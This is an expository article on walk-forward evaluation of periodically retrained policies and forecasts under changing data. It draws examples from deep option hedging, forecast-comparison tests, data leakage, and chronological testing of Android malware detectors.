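# Evaluating periodically retrained policies when the data change: rolling windows and outcome distributions

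## Learned policies and data that change over time

A learned policy is a rule, obtained by fitting a model to data, that maps observations to an action. It may set how much of a share index a bank sells to hedge an option, how a fund divides its money, or which patients a hospital admits. The data-generating process is the unknown mechanism, such as a market or a population of patients, that produces both the observations and the outcomes. Because this process changes, operators periodically retrain their policies on recent data. This makes evaluation difficult, because last year's score measures a policy that is no longer in use, under conditions that may have passed.

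The usual remedy is rolling evaluation, also called walk-forward evaluation, which trains a policy on one stretch of past data, tests it on the next stretch, then moves forward in time and repeats. Robert Pardo described it for trading rules in his 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems*, calling it "walk-forward analysis". The practice also has roots in forecast evaluation and in data-stream learning, where researchers score a model on each new observation before training on it. For forecast evaluation, *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) cites a 1984 paper by A. P. Dawid and a 2000 review by L. J. Tashman.

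### A policy that hedges an option

A call option on the S&P 500 share index gives its owner the right to buy the index at a fixed price, called the strike. The call gains value when the index rises and loses value when it falls. The owner can reduce this exposure by selling some of the index short, so that gains on one position offset losses on the other. The hedge ratio, written δ, is how much of the index to sell, and the owner needs to revise it as prices move.

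Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained neural networks to choose δ once a day. Each network takes four inputs: the index's forward price relative to the strike, the time left until the option expires, the hedge already in place, and the implied volatility (the size of future index swings that the option's current price implies). The policy is the function that maps these inputs to the next day's hedge ratio. Zernikov compared it with the Black-Scholes delta, recomputed every day from current prices. This delta is the hedge ratio from a 1973 formula that assumes constant volatility.

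If C is the price of the call and S the level of the index, the profit or loss from day t to day t+1 is

Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ − δₜ(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ),

less any trading costs, which Zernikov set to zero. Suppose the index rises by 10 and the call by 6. A hedge ratio of 0.5 leaves a gain of 6 − 5 = 1, and a ratio of 0.6 leaves nothing.

An episode is one complete run of decisions that yields one outcome. Here an episode is 21 trading days of hedging a single option, and the outcome is the sum of the 21 daily results, though other outcome measures are possible. Zernikov trained the networks on a daily reward that falls in proportion to that day's loss and does not rise with a gain, so a loss on Tuesday counts in full even if a gain on Wednesday offsets it. An episode can therefore end with a respectable total but a poor accumulated reward.

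The episodes replay historical prices, on the assumption that the hedger's trades would not have moved them. Zernikov could therefore work out what the Black-Scholes hedge would have earned on the same episodes. A hospital cannot do the same, because its records cover only what happened to a patient after the decision the staff made, not what would have happened after a different one.

Training also involves chance. The network starts from random weights, and the training program draws episodes at random and adds noise to the actions to try out different hedges. A number called the seed fixes this randomness for each run. Two runs on identical data with different seeds give different policies, sometimes with noticeably different results. Zernikov's main results use one run per test year, with two further seeds as a check. More runs give a better idea of how much the results depend on the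 seed. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of financial forecasting models, used ten seeds for each of seven model designs in each of eight test years, a total of 560 training runs.

### What it means for the data to change

Let X denote the observations and Y the outcome that follows them. At time t, the pair has a joint probability law Pₜ(X, Y), which gives the chance of every combination of the two. The process is stationary if this law is the same at all times and non-stationary if it depends on t. For a series of days, stationarity also requires that the chance of any given run of days not depend on the date it begins. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) expresses the same idea by treating time as a random variable. The process is then non-stationary exactly when time and data are statistically dependent.

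A market can alternate between calm and turbulent months and still be stationary, as long as the probabilities of switching between them stay fixed. A price record of realistic length is not always enough to tell whether the process has changed. Ten years of prices with one crisis, for example, fit a fixed process with rare crises about as well as they fit a process that changed.

The joint distribution factors into two parts, Pₜ(X, Y) = Pₜ(X) Pₜ(Y | X), and either can change. When Pₜ(X), the distribution of inputs, changes, some situations become more common and others less. When Pₜ(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes, the same situation tends to lead to a different outcome. Researchers often call the first "virtual drift" or "covariate shift" and the second "real drift" or "concept drift", though usage varies, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates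 the competing names. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that one can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any outcomes, while detecting a change in the relation typically requires them. When outcomes arrive late, changes in the relation are therefore usually detected late too.

For the hedger, a year with more days of high implied volatility is a change in the inputs. A change in the relation between implied volatility and the index is harder to see and more expensive. Zernikov's policies usually sold less of the index than Black-Scholes prescribes, which makes sense if implied volatility tends to rise when the index falls, because that rise supports the price of the call. In 2022, on days when the index fell, rises in implied volatility offset only 7.9% of the loss that the fall caused,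 the smallest share in any test year up to then. Selling less of the index had worked in most earlier years, but in 2022 it left the position underhedged.

Sequential decisions need a finer breakdown, because the action and the present state can both affect what comes next. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, attach a time index to every component of the decision process. Three of these components matter most here:

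- The transitions are the probabilities of tomorrow's state given today's state and action. They change if, say, volatility begins to respond differently to a fall in the index.
- The reward is the score attached to each step. It changes if trading costs go up, or if the bank decides to penalise large losses more heavily.
- The observations are what the policy receives as input. They change if a data vendor alters its method of computing implied volatility, even though the market itself has stayed the same.

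*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that research has concentrated on transitions and rewards. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes changing observations as underexplored.

Some changes in the data do not change the best policy. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that shifts in how often each state occurs, or in the policy that collected the data, do not affect the function that determines the best action, whereas shifts in transitions and rewards do. This result applies to the best policy, but a policy learned from limited data may perform poorly in states that were rare during training. If those states become common, its results will get worse even though the best policy has not changed.

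Changes also differ in their timing. An abrupt change, or break, replaces one law with another at once, as when an exchange rewrites its rules overnight. Slower change is drift in the narrow sense, though data-stream researchers use "concept drift" for breaks as well. Cerqueira and colleagues separate two forms of slower change. In one, the old and new laws coexist for a while and a growing share of observations comes from the new one. In the other, a single law evolves continuously. A stretch during which the process is roughly constant is a regime, and regimes can recur. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons of the year as its example, and financial markets may alternate between calm and crisis. Recurrence matters for retraining because data from an old regime are mostly a hindrance after a permanent break but may be the most useful data available if the regime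 returns.

### Why one test set is not enough

The standard way to test a learned model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and score the model on the part set aside. This works when the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it can be badly misleading when they are ordered in time. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study of ship fuel consumption, used measurements taken every second aboard a coast guard icebreaker. Under a random 80:20 split, two models built from decision trees reached an R² of 0.99 and 0.98 on the test data, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The same models scored −0.36 and −0.10 when trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the last 20%.

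The ranking of the models also changed. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had trailed far behind at 0.80 under the random split but rose to 0.84 under the chronological one, so anyone who chose a model by the random split would have picked one of the worst. Repeating the random split did not help, because ten new splits all shared the same flaw and gave almost identical scores. This reversal is more extreme than one should generally expect, but *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of prediction tasks on tabular data, found a milder effect of the same kind. The lead of the tree-based method XGBoost shrank when time-based splits replaced random ones.

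A random split causes two separate problems. The first is leakage between neighbouring observations. A reading taken at noon is nearly identical to one taken a second later, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model can score well by interpolating. Li demonstrates this with simulated returns that are pure noise, so past returns cannot predict future ones. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 daily returns from smoothed past returns. Li's model found the most similar day in the training data and copied its outcome. With shuffled data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.32 with the actual outcomes, because the outcomes of two adjacent days share 19 of their 20 returns. Testing on contiguous blocks instead reduced the correlation to 0.004.

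Option data can leak information in another way. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) warns that when a dataset follows many units over time, a random split leaks information across similar units as well as across dates. Several of Zernikov's options cover the same 21 days and so share one path of the index. A random split of episodes would put some of these in the training set and nearly identical ones in the test set.

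The other fault arises when the distribution of the data changes over time. A model trained on data from after the test date has then already learned from the regime in which it is tested, an advantage a deployed model never has. Leaving a gap between training and test data does not fix this. Li concludes that gaps can deal with dependence between nearby observations, but that non-stationarity calls for training strictly on the past.

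A single chronological split meets that requirement, but it scores only one trained version in one period, and periods differ. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random and chronological splits for three models that predict clicks on advertisements, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. At one test date, the random split overstated the AUC by about 0.014 for all three models. At another, the two splits gave AUCs within 0.001 of each other. Generalizing from either date alone would have given a wrong estimate of how much random splits overstate performance.

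Whether the results favor the hedging policy over Black-Scholes depends on the test year. The version that Zernikov tested on 2021 beat Black-Scholes by 1.67 units of accumulated reward per episode. The version tested on 2022, trained the same way with one more year of data, did worse than Black-Scholes by 1.91 units. Both differences are statistically significant.

Li also gives a lower bound on the error that untested periods can cause. Suppose we want to estimate a model's average loss over a whole record, the test data cover a share β of it, and the loss on the rest could differ by Δ without affecting the test results. Then any estimate based on those results has a worst-case expected error of at least (1 − β)Δ/2. If a fifth of the record is tested, this bound is 0.4Δ. Testing on more of the record can lower the bound, but using a better statistical method cannot.

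### Repeating the test and keeping the spread

One response is to repeat training and testing through time. Zernikov tested a policy on each year from 2015 to 2023, training on earlier years and using the year just before the test year to choose among candidate versions. The nine results come from nine different policies, so they describe the procedure that produced those policies and show how its performance varied as the market changed. They cannot show how the procedure would perform in market conditions that did not occur in those nine years.

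The other response is to look at the spread of outcomes as well as the average. In 2023 Zernikov's policy earned slightly more per episode than Black-Scholes, and the variance of its results below target was about 15% lower. Its ordinary variance was about 70% higher because the policy left part of the exposure to a rising index unhedged, and some episodes ended with large gains. A trader worried only about losses would accept the higher ordinary variance, but a dealer whose job is to keep every position close to zero would not, and comparing means doesn't help either of them choose a policy. Comparing whole distributions requires other tools, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, or dominance rules that establish when one distribution is better for a broad class of users.

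An average also depends on the mix of episodes it covers. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a policy that hedges with a second option as well as the index, on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022, and found that its advantage over standard practice was concentrated in episodes of high volatility. The average advantage in such a test therefore depends on how many volatile episodes the period includes. Run and Ding similarly note that two policies can have the same average return even if one recovers at once after each change in the environment while the other fails badly after every change and makes up the difference in the quiet periods between.

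## The retraining procedure as the thing being tested

The trained versions in a rolling evaluation all come from the same recipe, called the retraining procedure. It covers the model class, the tuning rule, the training window (the stretch of past data used for one round of training) and the retraining interval (the time between rounds). A training window is rolling if its length is fixed and expanding if the operator keeps the old data.

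Economists have argued for three decades about whether to test a forecasting model or the procedure that produces it. A forecast is a very simple kind of policy in which the action is a number and the loss depends on how far that number is from the actual outcome.

### The case for testing the whole method

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) argued that a comparison of forecasts should test the "forecasting method", meaning the model together with every choice made in fitting it. Their earlier working paper of the same title (Giacomini and White, 2003) explains the reasoning in more detail.

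A forecaster's future losses depend on a model's estimated parameters, because nobody knows the true ones. A good model can therefore forecast badly if the estimates are imprecise or the parameters have changed since they were estimated.

The estimates in turn depend on the model and on the forecaster's choice of estimation technique, length of history and perhaps weights that favor recent observations. Each choice affects future losses, so a comparison that ignores these choices leaves out part of what determines the losses it is meant to predict.

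The remaining premise is that the data-generating process changes. Statistical agencies redefine their variables, and laws and trading technology change. A forecaster then has good reason to discard old data and estimate on at most the latest m observations. Because m is bounded, estimation error does not vanish as the record grows. The forecaster uses a newly estimated version of the model at each test date, so the average loss over n dates is an average over versions as well as outcomes, and it estimates the expected loss of the method.

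Earlier theory let the training sample grow along with the test sample, which makes estimation error vanish in the limit. Giacomini and White kept the training sample size m bounded and let only the test sample size n grow. Their results allow the distribution of the data to change, as long as observations far apart in time are nearly independent. They also allow almost any estimation technique, and the loss can be economic, such as forgone profit. They exclude expanding windows, because estimation error would eventually disappear as the window grew.

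### A true model that forecasts worse

Suppose outcomes are independent, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster always predicts zero. Another predicts the mean of the last m outcomes. The second forecaster has the right model, since the outcomes vary around a constant, nonzero mean.

Both forecasts incur the unavoidable variance of 1. Predicting zero adds the square of its bias, 0.1² = 0.01. The rolling mean is unbiased, but its estimation error has variance 1/m. The expected squared errors are therefore

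zero: 1 + 0.01  rolling mean: 1 + 1/m.

The rolling mean is better only if 1/m is less than 0.01, which requires a window of more than 100 observations. At m = 50, its error is 1.020, compared with 1.010 for the alternative. Lengthening the window to m = 200 lowers the error to 1.005, so the same model now beats the alternative.

### Comparing models at their best parameters

The older tradition starts from West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*. As Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, West's approach uses the test results to learn how accurate the forecasts would be if we knew the true parameter values, while Giacomini and White's uses them to learn how accurate the forecasts are with estimated parameters. In the example, the model with a mean is better by 0.01 for every m when both models use their true parameter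 values.

The test errors all come from estimated versions of the model, so West worked out how much estimation adds to the uncertainty of the average loss. The variance has three parts: the variation with known parameters, the variation due to estimating them, and their covariance. The weights on the last two depend on the ratio of test observations to training observations. When the two samples are equally large, the estimation part has a weight of 1 for a model fitted once and 2/3 for one refitted on a rolling window. The correction for estimation disappears if the test sample is very short relative to the training sample, and often also if the forecaster fits and evaluates the model with the same loss.

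West's formula fails when one model is a special case of the other, as predicting zero is a special case of predicting a mean. If the true mean were zero, the two models would make identical forecasts at their best parameters, and the variance of the difference would be zero. Clark and McCracken developed separate critical values for such comparisons. Giacomini and White's approach avoids the problem because a mean estimated over a bounded window keeps fluctuating, so the two forecasts still differ.

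West's question is the right one for finding out whether average returns differ from zero. The other question suits anyone who has to forecast tomorrow's value from the last 50 observations or who operates a retrained policy.

West's question is harder for learned models because they have many parameters and often need a lot of data to estimate them. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, give two conditions under which the usual interval, the average test loss plus or minus two standard errors, is still valid for the loss at the best parameters. First, small errors in the parameters must have almost no effect on the expected loss, which holds when training and evaluation use the same loss. Second, the estimates must converge quickly. If they converge slowly and the test sample is about as large as the training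 sample, estimation error can make the interval invalid even when the model is correct.

Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, adds a correction so that the losses need not match, and allows refitting at every date. Both papers assume stationary data, so one set of parameters is best throughout. When the process changes, the best parameters generally change too.

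A more practical obstacle is that West's correction requires details of the estimation that most forecasters keep private. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) address this in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*. Their test averages the loss differences over many windows, each so short relative to the record that estimation error becomes negligible. They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the survey's forecasts beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions and were comparable to them in calmer times.

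### Equal accuracy given today's information

Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter hypothesis, the "conditional" one in their title. Under this hypothesis, the two methods have the same expected loss in the next period at every date, given everything known by then. If it is false, some variable available today predicts the difference in their losses, and the forecaster can use it to switch between methods. Giacomini and White suggest regressing past loss differences on a few such variables, for instance a business-cycle indicator, and using the method with the lower predicted loss.

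Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that this hypothesis is almost never true. For an outcome y and forecasts f and g,

(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y).

Because both forecasts are known today, the expected difference is zero only if the forecasts coincide or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Giacomini and White had stated this condition themselves in 2003 and used it to generate data for their simulations. They computed two forecasts from US inflation figures, then set each outcome to the midpoint plus noise.

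There is no reason to expect real outcomes to follow the midpoint of two forecasts, because the forecasts contain estimation errors that don't affect the outcomes. Zhu and Timmermann also prove, more generally, that if the expected outcome depends at all on data older than the training window, no two distinct forecasts from that window can satisfy the hypothesis, whatever learning method produced them.

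In the example, let r be today's rolling mean. The expected squared error of predicting zero, minus that of predicting r, is

0.01 − (r − 0.1)².

This is positive when r lies between 0 and 0.2, zero when r equals either value, and negative outside that range. At m = 100 the two methods tie on average. If the outcomes are normally distributed, though, the rolling mean is the better forecast on about 68% of dates and loses by larger amounts on the rest. Even at m = 50, where it loses on average, it is better on about 52% of dates.

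McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which shares its main title with Giacomini and White's paper, constructed processes that satisfy the hypothesis. In one of them, the expected value of each outcome is halfway between zero and the mean of the last m outcomes. If the forecaster uses a window of any other length, the hypothesis is false. McCracken concedes that such processes are strange, and adds an example with three banks that forecast inflation. Morgan Stanley can be as accurate as both J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs, in the conditional sense, only if J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always issue identical forecasts.

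### How the tests perform

A test at the 5% level should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. In McCracken's simulations, the simplest version of the conditional test did so 4% to 7% of the time for forecasts one step ahead. A version that also used the latest known loss difference as a predictor did much worse at long horizons. With 25 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, it rejected a true hypothesis about 40% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, the rate fell to 8% or 9%.

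The tests also often failed to reject false hypotheses. When the process matched a window of 75 observations but the forecaster used 25, the simple version of the test rejected the false hypothesis in 15% of simulations with 175 one-step forecasts and in 49% with 1,000. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Equality on average is a more sensible hypothesis, and in the example it holds at m = 100, but testing it requires a different calculation of the standard error. The simplest Giacomini-White statistic assumes that one-step loss differences are uncorrelated over time, which is true under the conditional hypothesis. Under equality on average they are usually correlated, because consecutive rolling means share all but one of their observations. Zhu and Timmermann simulated strongly skewed outcomes with a 10-observation window and 1,000 forecasts.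 The simple statistic rejected equality on average 51% of the time even though it was true, and a standard correction for correlation only reduced this to 34%. Splitting the record into two blocks and comparing their averages reduced it to 8%.

Skewness accounts for much of this. Giacomini and White's own test of equality on average does correct for correlation. An earlier simulation study, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019), applied the test to normally distributed outcomes and one-step forecasts from rolling windows, and found rejection rates between 3% and 9%.

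The same study found a more serious failure when the forecaster fits the model only once. Suppose a single training sample of 100 observations has a mean of 0.25, and the forecaster uses that number from then on. Predicting zero will be better by 0.0125 per period throughout the test. Had the sample mean been 0.12, the fitted forecast would have been better. The two methods tie when averaged over all possible training samples, but the test uses only one training sample, so with enough test data it is certain to detect a difference. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020), a short note in *Econometrica*, reports a counterexample of this kind to earlier claims that the statistic is approximately normal. Evaluating the procedure requires repeated training, because a longer test only provides more information about the version in use.

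Researchers still use the conditional test. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), for example, applies it as a robustness check when comparing more sophisticated models with ordinary linear regression. As *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) explains, the test in practice examines only one implication of the hypothesis, namely that the loss difference multiplied by some chosen variables averages to zero. This can be true even when the full hypothesis is false. With a suitable standard error, a rejection can reasonably be read as evidence that the chosen variables help predict which method will do better, which is useful to someone who could switch methods.

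The case for testing the whole method does not depend on the conditional hypothesis. Neither Zhu and Timmermann nor McCracken disputes that forecasts come from estimated parameters, or that the window affects their quality. McCracken's simulations support the point, since changing only the window made a true hypothesis false.

### From forecasts to learned policies

In each of Zernikov's test years, one trained network hedges many episodes, as in McCracken's case of a model fitted once. The gain over Black-Scholes in 2021 and the loss in 2022 can therefore both be statistically significant even if the retraining procedure performs the same as Black-Scholes on average. There are only nine results for judging the procedure, one per test year, however many episodes each year contains. Zernikov's training data also grow by a year at each retraining, so the Giacomini-White theory, which requires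 a bounded window, does not apply.

Past results measure the retraining procedure that produced them. If an operator tests yearly retraining and then deploys monthly retraining, or changes the length of the training window, the results are for a different procedure from the one deployed.

Tuning is also part of the procedure. A forecaster might compute rolling means over both 50 and 200 observations, and each month use whichever had the smaller error over the past year. This is a new method, and its expected loss can differ from that of either fixed window. To evaluate it, the forecaster has to repeat the selection at every test date, using only the data available by then, as Zernikov did.

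How to treat random seeds depends on the question. Quaini regards the seed as "fitting randomness", independent of the data, and the quantity being estimated does not depend on it. But for an operator who has to deploy a model, the rule for handling seeds affects the result. Suppose that training adds random noise with variance 0.01 to the rolling mean over 200 observations. Its expected squared error rises from 1.005 to 1.015, which is higher than the 1.010 from always forecasting zero. If the operator trains ten versions with independent noise and averages their forecasts, the expected error falls to 1.006, below that of forecasting zero. Averaging the ten versions' scores instead gives about 1.015, the expected error of deploying one version with a random seed. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data is a third procedure, with its own expected error.

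## How a rolling evaluation is run

A rolling evaluation simulates retraining a policy on a fixed schedule. Let t be the date a newly trained policy goes into use. Each round has a training window of length T_train, a validation window of length T_val for choosing settings, and a test window of length T_test. Successive rounds are T_step apart.

1. Train candidate policies on [t − T_val − T_train, t − T_val), a range that includes its first date but not its last. Without a validation slice, this is simply [t − T_train, t).
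2. Score the candidates on the validation slice, [t − T_val, t), and keep the best one.
3. Freeze that policy. It still responds to each day's inputs, but its parameters no longer change.
4. Run it on the test window, [t, t + T_test), and record the outcome of every episode.
5. Move t forward by T_step and return to step 1, until there is no room for another full test window.
6. Join the test windows in date order.

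If the whole test period has length L, the number of rounds is

K = ⌊(L − T_test) / T_step⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

*AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) uses this layout for a policy that buys some of the shares in a stock index and sells others short in equal value. The training window is 36 months, and the validation slice, test window and step are six months each. The test period runs from 2014 to 2024, or 132 months, so there are K = (132 − 6)/6 + 1 = 22 windows.

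| Round | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jul 2010 – Jun 2013 | Jul – Dec 2013 | Jan – Jun 2014 |
| 2 | Jan 2011 – Dec 2013 | Jan – Jun 2014 | Jul – Dec 2014 |
| 3 | Jul 2011 – Jun 2014 | Jul – Dec 2014 | Jan – Jun 2015 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 22 | Jan 2021 – Dec 2023 | Jan – Jun 2024 | Jul – Dec 2024 |

Consecutive training windows share 30 of their 36 months, so consecutive policies are trained on mostly the same data even though their test windows do not overlap.

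Round 2 chooses its settings on the first half of 2014, which was the test window of round 1. This is legitimate because an operator retraining in July 2014 would have had those data. Holding out a validation slice means that the policy never trains on the six months before the test window, so by the end of that window its newest training data are a year old. An operator could choose the settings and then retrain on the training and validation data combined, but the evaluation would have to do the same.

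When T_step equals T_test, the joined windows form a continuous record in which every day appears once, under the policy that would have been in use. However, Belyakov starts each round with an empty portfolio, and the policy takes about ten trading days to build its positions, which causes a small dip at the start of each test window. A real fund would still hold the previous policy's portfolio and would pay to move from it to the new one. A hedger needs a rule for whether the old policy keeps hedging options still open on the changeover date until they expire or the new policy takes over.

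### Which data and weights carry over

Belyakov uses a rolling training window. With an expanding window, the last round would have trained on 162 months (July 2010 to December 2023) instead of 36. These terms are not standard. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, calls the expanding version "growing-window" and uses "rolling-origin" only for a scheme that trains on a growing block and tests on all later data.

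The operator must also decide whether each round of training starts from scratch or from the previous round's weights. Belyakov resets the network's weights every time. Continuing from the previous weights usually takes less computation, but the network may retain something it learned from data that have since left the window. Its memory is then longer than T_train, and the window may not be bounded as Giacomini and White's theory requires. Continuing also makes each version depend on all the earlier ones, so the evaluation has to run the rounds in order, and a bad round can damage later ones.

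### How information from the future gets in

Each round should use only information that an operator could have had at time t. The windows must be in date order for this, but date order alone doesn't guarantee it.

The outcome of a training example can extend into the test window. Suppose a model learns to predict the return over the next 20 trading days and goes into use on 1 July. A training example dated 24 June has an outcome that depends on prices in July, so the model trains on part of its own test window. Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps the test window. If testing starts in January, a 21-day hedging episode that begins in mid-December should also be removed. If there is a validation slice, training examples whose outcome periods overlap it should be purged as well.

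An embargo removes a further stretch of training data just after a test block, because the effects of events in the test period can persist. A 5% embargo on 1,000 observations removes 50. Embargoes matter in cross-validation, where training data can come from after the test as well as before it. Marcos López de Prado, who introduced purged cross-validation in 2017, also developed a combinatorial version that tests on many selections of blocks. In a forward evaluation, no training data follow the test window, so this kind of embargo has nothing to remove, although some people use the word for a gap left before the test.

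A leak is easier to miss in data preparation. Models usually train on inputs rescaled by their mean and standard deviation. If an analyst computes these statistics over the whole record, a policy trained on data up to 2017 receives inputs whose scale already reflects the market turmoil of 2020. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (Lucius, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing them from the training data alone. The same rule applies to selecting inputs and filling in missing values.

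The choice of assets can also leak future information into the evaluation. For six of the seven stock indices in Belyakov's study, the policy could trade only the shares that belonged to the index at the time. The historical lists for the Shanghai index were incomplete, so Belyakov used the membership of 1 February 2025 throughout. This excludes companies that dropped out before then, so even in 2014 the policy could choose only from companies that would still be in the index in 2025. This probably inflates the Shanghai results, though not necessarily by the same amount for every strategy.

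A component trained elsewhere can also bring in information from after the training period. Chen and Kawashima (2025), in *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO*, asked a language model to write 50 trading formulas and showed it only their training data to avoid looking ahead. But the model was a version of DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, and the stock data run from 2016 to 2024, so its training text very likely covers much of the test period.

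Tuning on the test windows is harder to rule out, because it can happen outside the code. Lucius and colleagues tried all twelve combinations of three trading frequencies and four levels of trading cost, and picked one partly because it gave the most robust Sharpe ratio on the test data. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, usually expressed per year.) Over four years, a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio varies by luck with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the best of twelve worthless strategies would score about 0.8 on average if their results were independent. The twelve combinations are closely related, so the effect is presumably much smaller, but the reported test score of 0.50 still comes from data that helped determine which combination was chosen.

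A rolling evaluation does not remove this problem. A researcher who looks at all 22 test windows, changes the reward function and runs everything again has tuned on the test data, even if each round is clean. In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, a study of index futures, Wright (2026) tries to prevent this with a "nested" walk-forward design. The design separates fitting, choosing settings and measuring performance, bars any use of the test data before the final scoring, and requires the analysis plan to be fixed in advance.

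The last problem is that some information arrives late. A company's accounts for the quarter ending in March are not public on 31 March, so Belyakov makes them available to the policy only 60 days later. Outcomes can take even longer. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) note in *TESSERACT*, a study of programs that detect malicious Android apps, that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An operator who retrains every month has only provisional verdicts on the newest apps, so an evaluation that trains on settled verdicts uses labels the operator would not yet have. If outcomes become known after a delay d, then for a policy retrained at time t, either the training examples must stop at t − d or the labels must be those available at t.

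### Test windows that overlap

T_step can be shorter than T_test. Chen and Kawashima trained a policy to weight their 50 formulas when trading individual stocks. Their main results come from training on the first 80% of the record and testing on the rest. As a further check on five stocks, they trained on two years, tested on the next year and advanced by six months, so each test window shared half its days with the next. They averaged the scores over all windows.

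The overlap between test windows does not cause leakage, because in every round the training data still precede the test data. But the average over windows counts every half-year twice, except the first and last. The windows also contain less information than their number suggests, because the roughly eleven that fit in the record together cover only six years.

The loss of information is easiest to calculate for a fixed strategy such as buying and holding a stock. If daily returns are independent with constant variance, the returns in two adjacent windows have a correlation of 0.5. Let σ² be the variance of one window's return. The variance of the average over K windows is then

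σ²(2K − 1)/K²,

compared with σ²/K for separate windows. For K = 11 the standard error is about 1.4 times what one would calculate by treating the windows as independent. The average is slightly less precise than one from six separate years.

When test windows overlap by half a year, two versions of a retrained policy face the same market during that time. One is new and the other is six months old, so comparing them on the same days gives some idea of how quickly a policy becomes outdated. The joined record needs only one version per day. Using the first six months of each one-year test window gives the record of an operator who retrains twice a year, while averaging over the full windows describes annual retraining with a mixture of starting dates.

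### A single split described as walk-forward

Lucius and colleagues trained a hedging policy on data up to the end of 2017, chose among saved versions on 2018 and 2019, and tested from 2020 to 2023. They call this both a "fixed train/validation/test split" and a "walk-forward split". The split is chronological, but the policy is trained only once and the windows don't move forward, so this is one round of the algorithm above, with K = 1. Schnaubelt's term, "last-block validation", is more accurate.

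A single round, however long, gives little idea of what would have happened if the operator had retrained in 2021 or 2022. Lucius and colleagues recommend periodic retraining and list additional walk-forward rounds as future work.

The study also includes a second split, with all the dates a year later. Over three seeds, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.45 on the original test period and 0.52 on the later one. The two splits together make a minimal rolling evaluation. But the test periods share three of their four years, and the later one leaves out 2020. The similar scores suggest that the result doesn't depend heavily on the cut-off date, but they are weak evidence of how the policy would perform in new market conditions.

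### What time order did to malware detectors

Pendlebury and colleagues also used a single chronological split, but with a different aim. They wanted to know how much of the published accuracy of malware detectors came from testing them on the wrong data. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and proposed three constraints on any test:

- All training apps must be older than all test apps.
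- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malicious apps in the test must match the share in actual use, which they put at about 10%.

Two malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each after training on the other nine, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split nearly always puts some members of each family in the training data. Cross-validation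 therefore rarely tests a detector on unfamiliar families, although in use it will meet families that did not exist when it was trained.

The third constraint mattered as much as the first, because a chronological test with the wrong mix of cases can be as misleading as a random split. With 90% malicious apps in both training and test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even when the data were split in strict time order. Precision stayed high because there were so few harmless apps to flag by mistake, and the scores barely showed the decline over time.

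To summarise a decline in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in test month k, and there are N months,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. This is an average in which the first and last months have half weight, so the same scores in reverse order also give 0.6. AUT measures the level of performance over a period, and one has to look at the monthly scores to see whether it is falling.

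Over the two test years, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that uses Drebin's inputs. Both the scores and the ranking differed from those in less realistic tests. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original publications, up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware, and Drebin and the neural network scored about the same in cross-validation on the new data.

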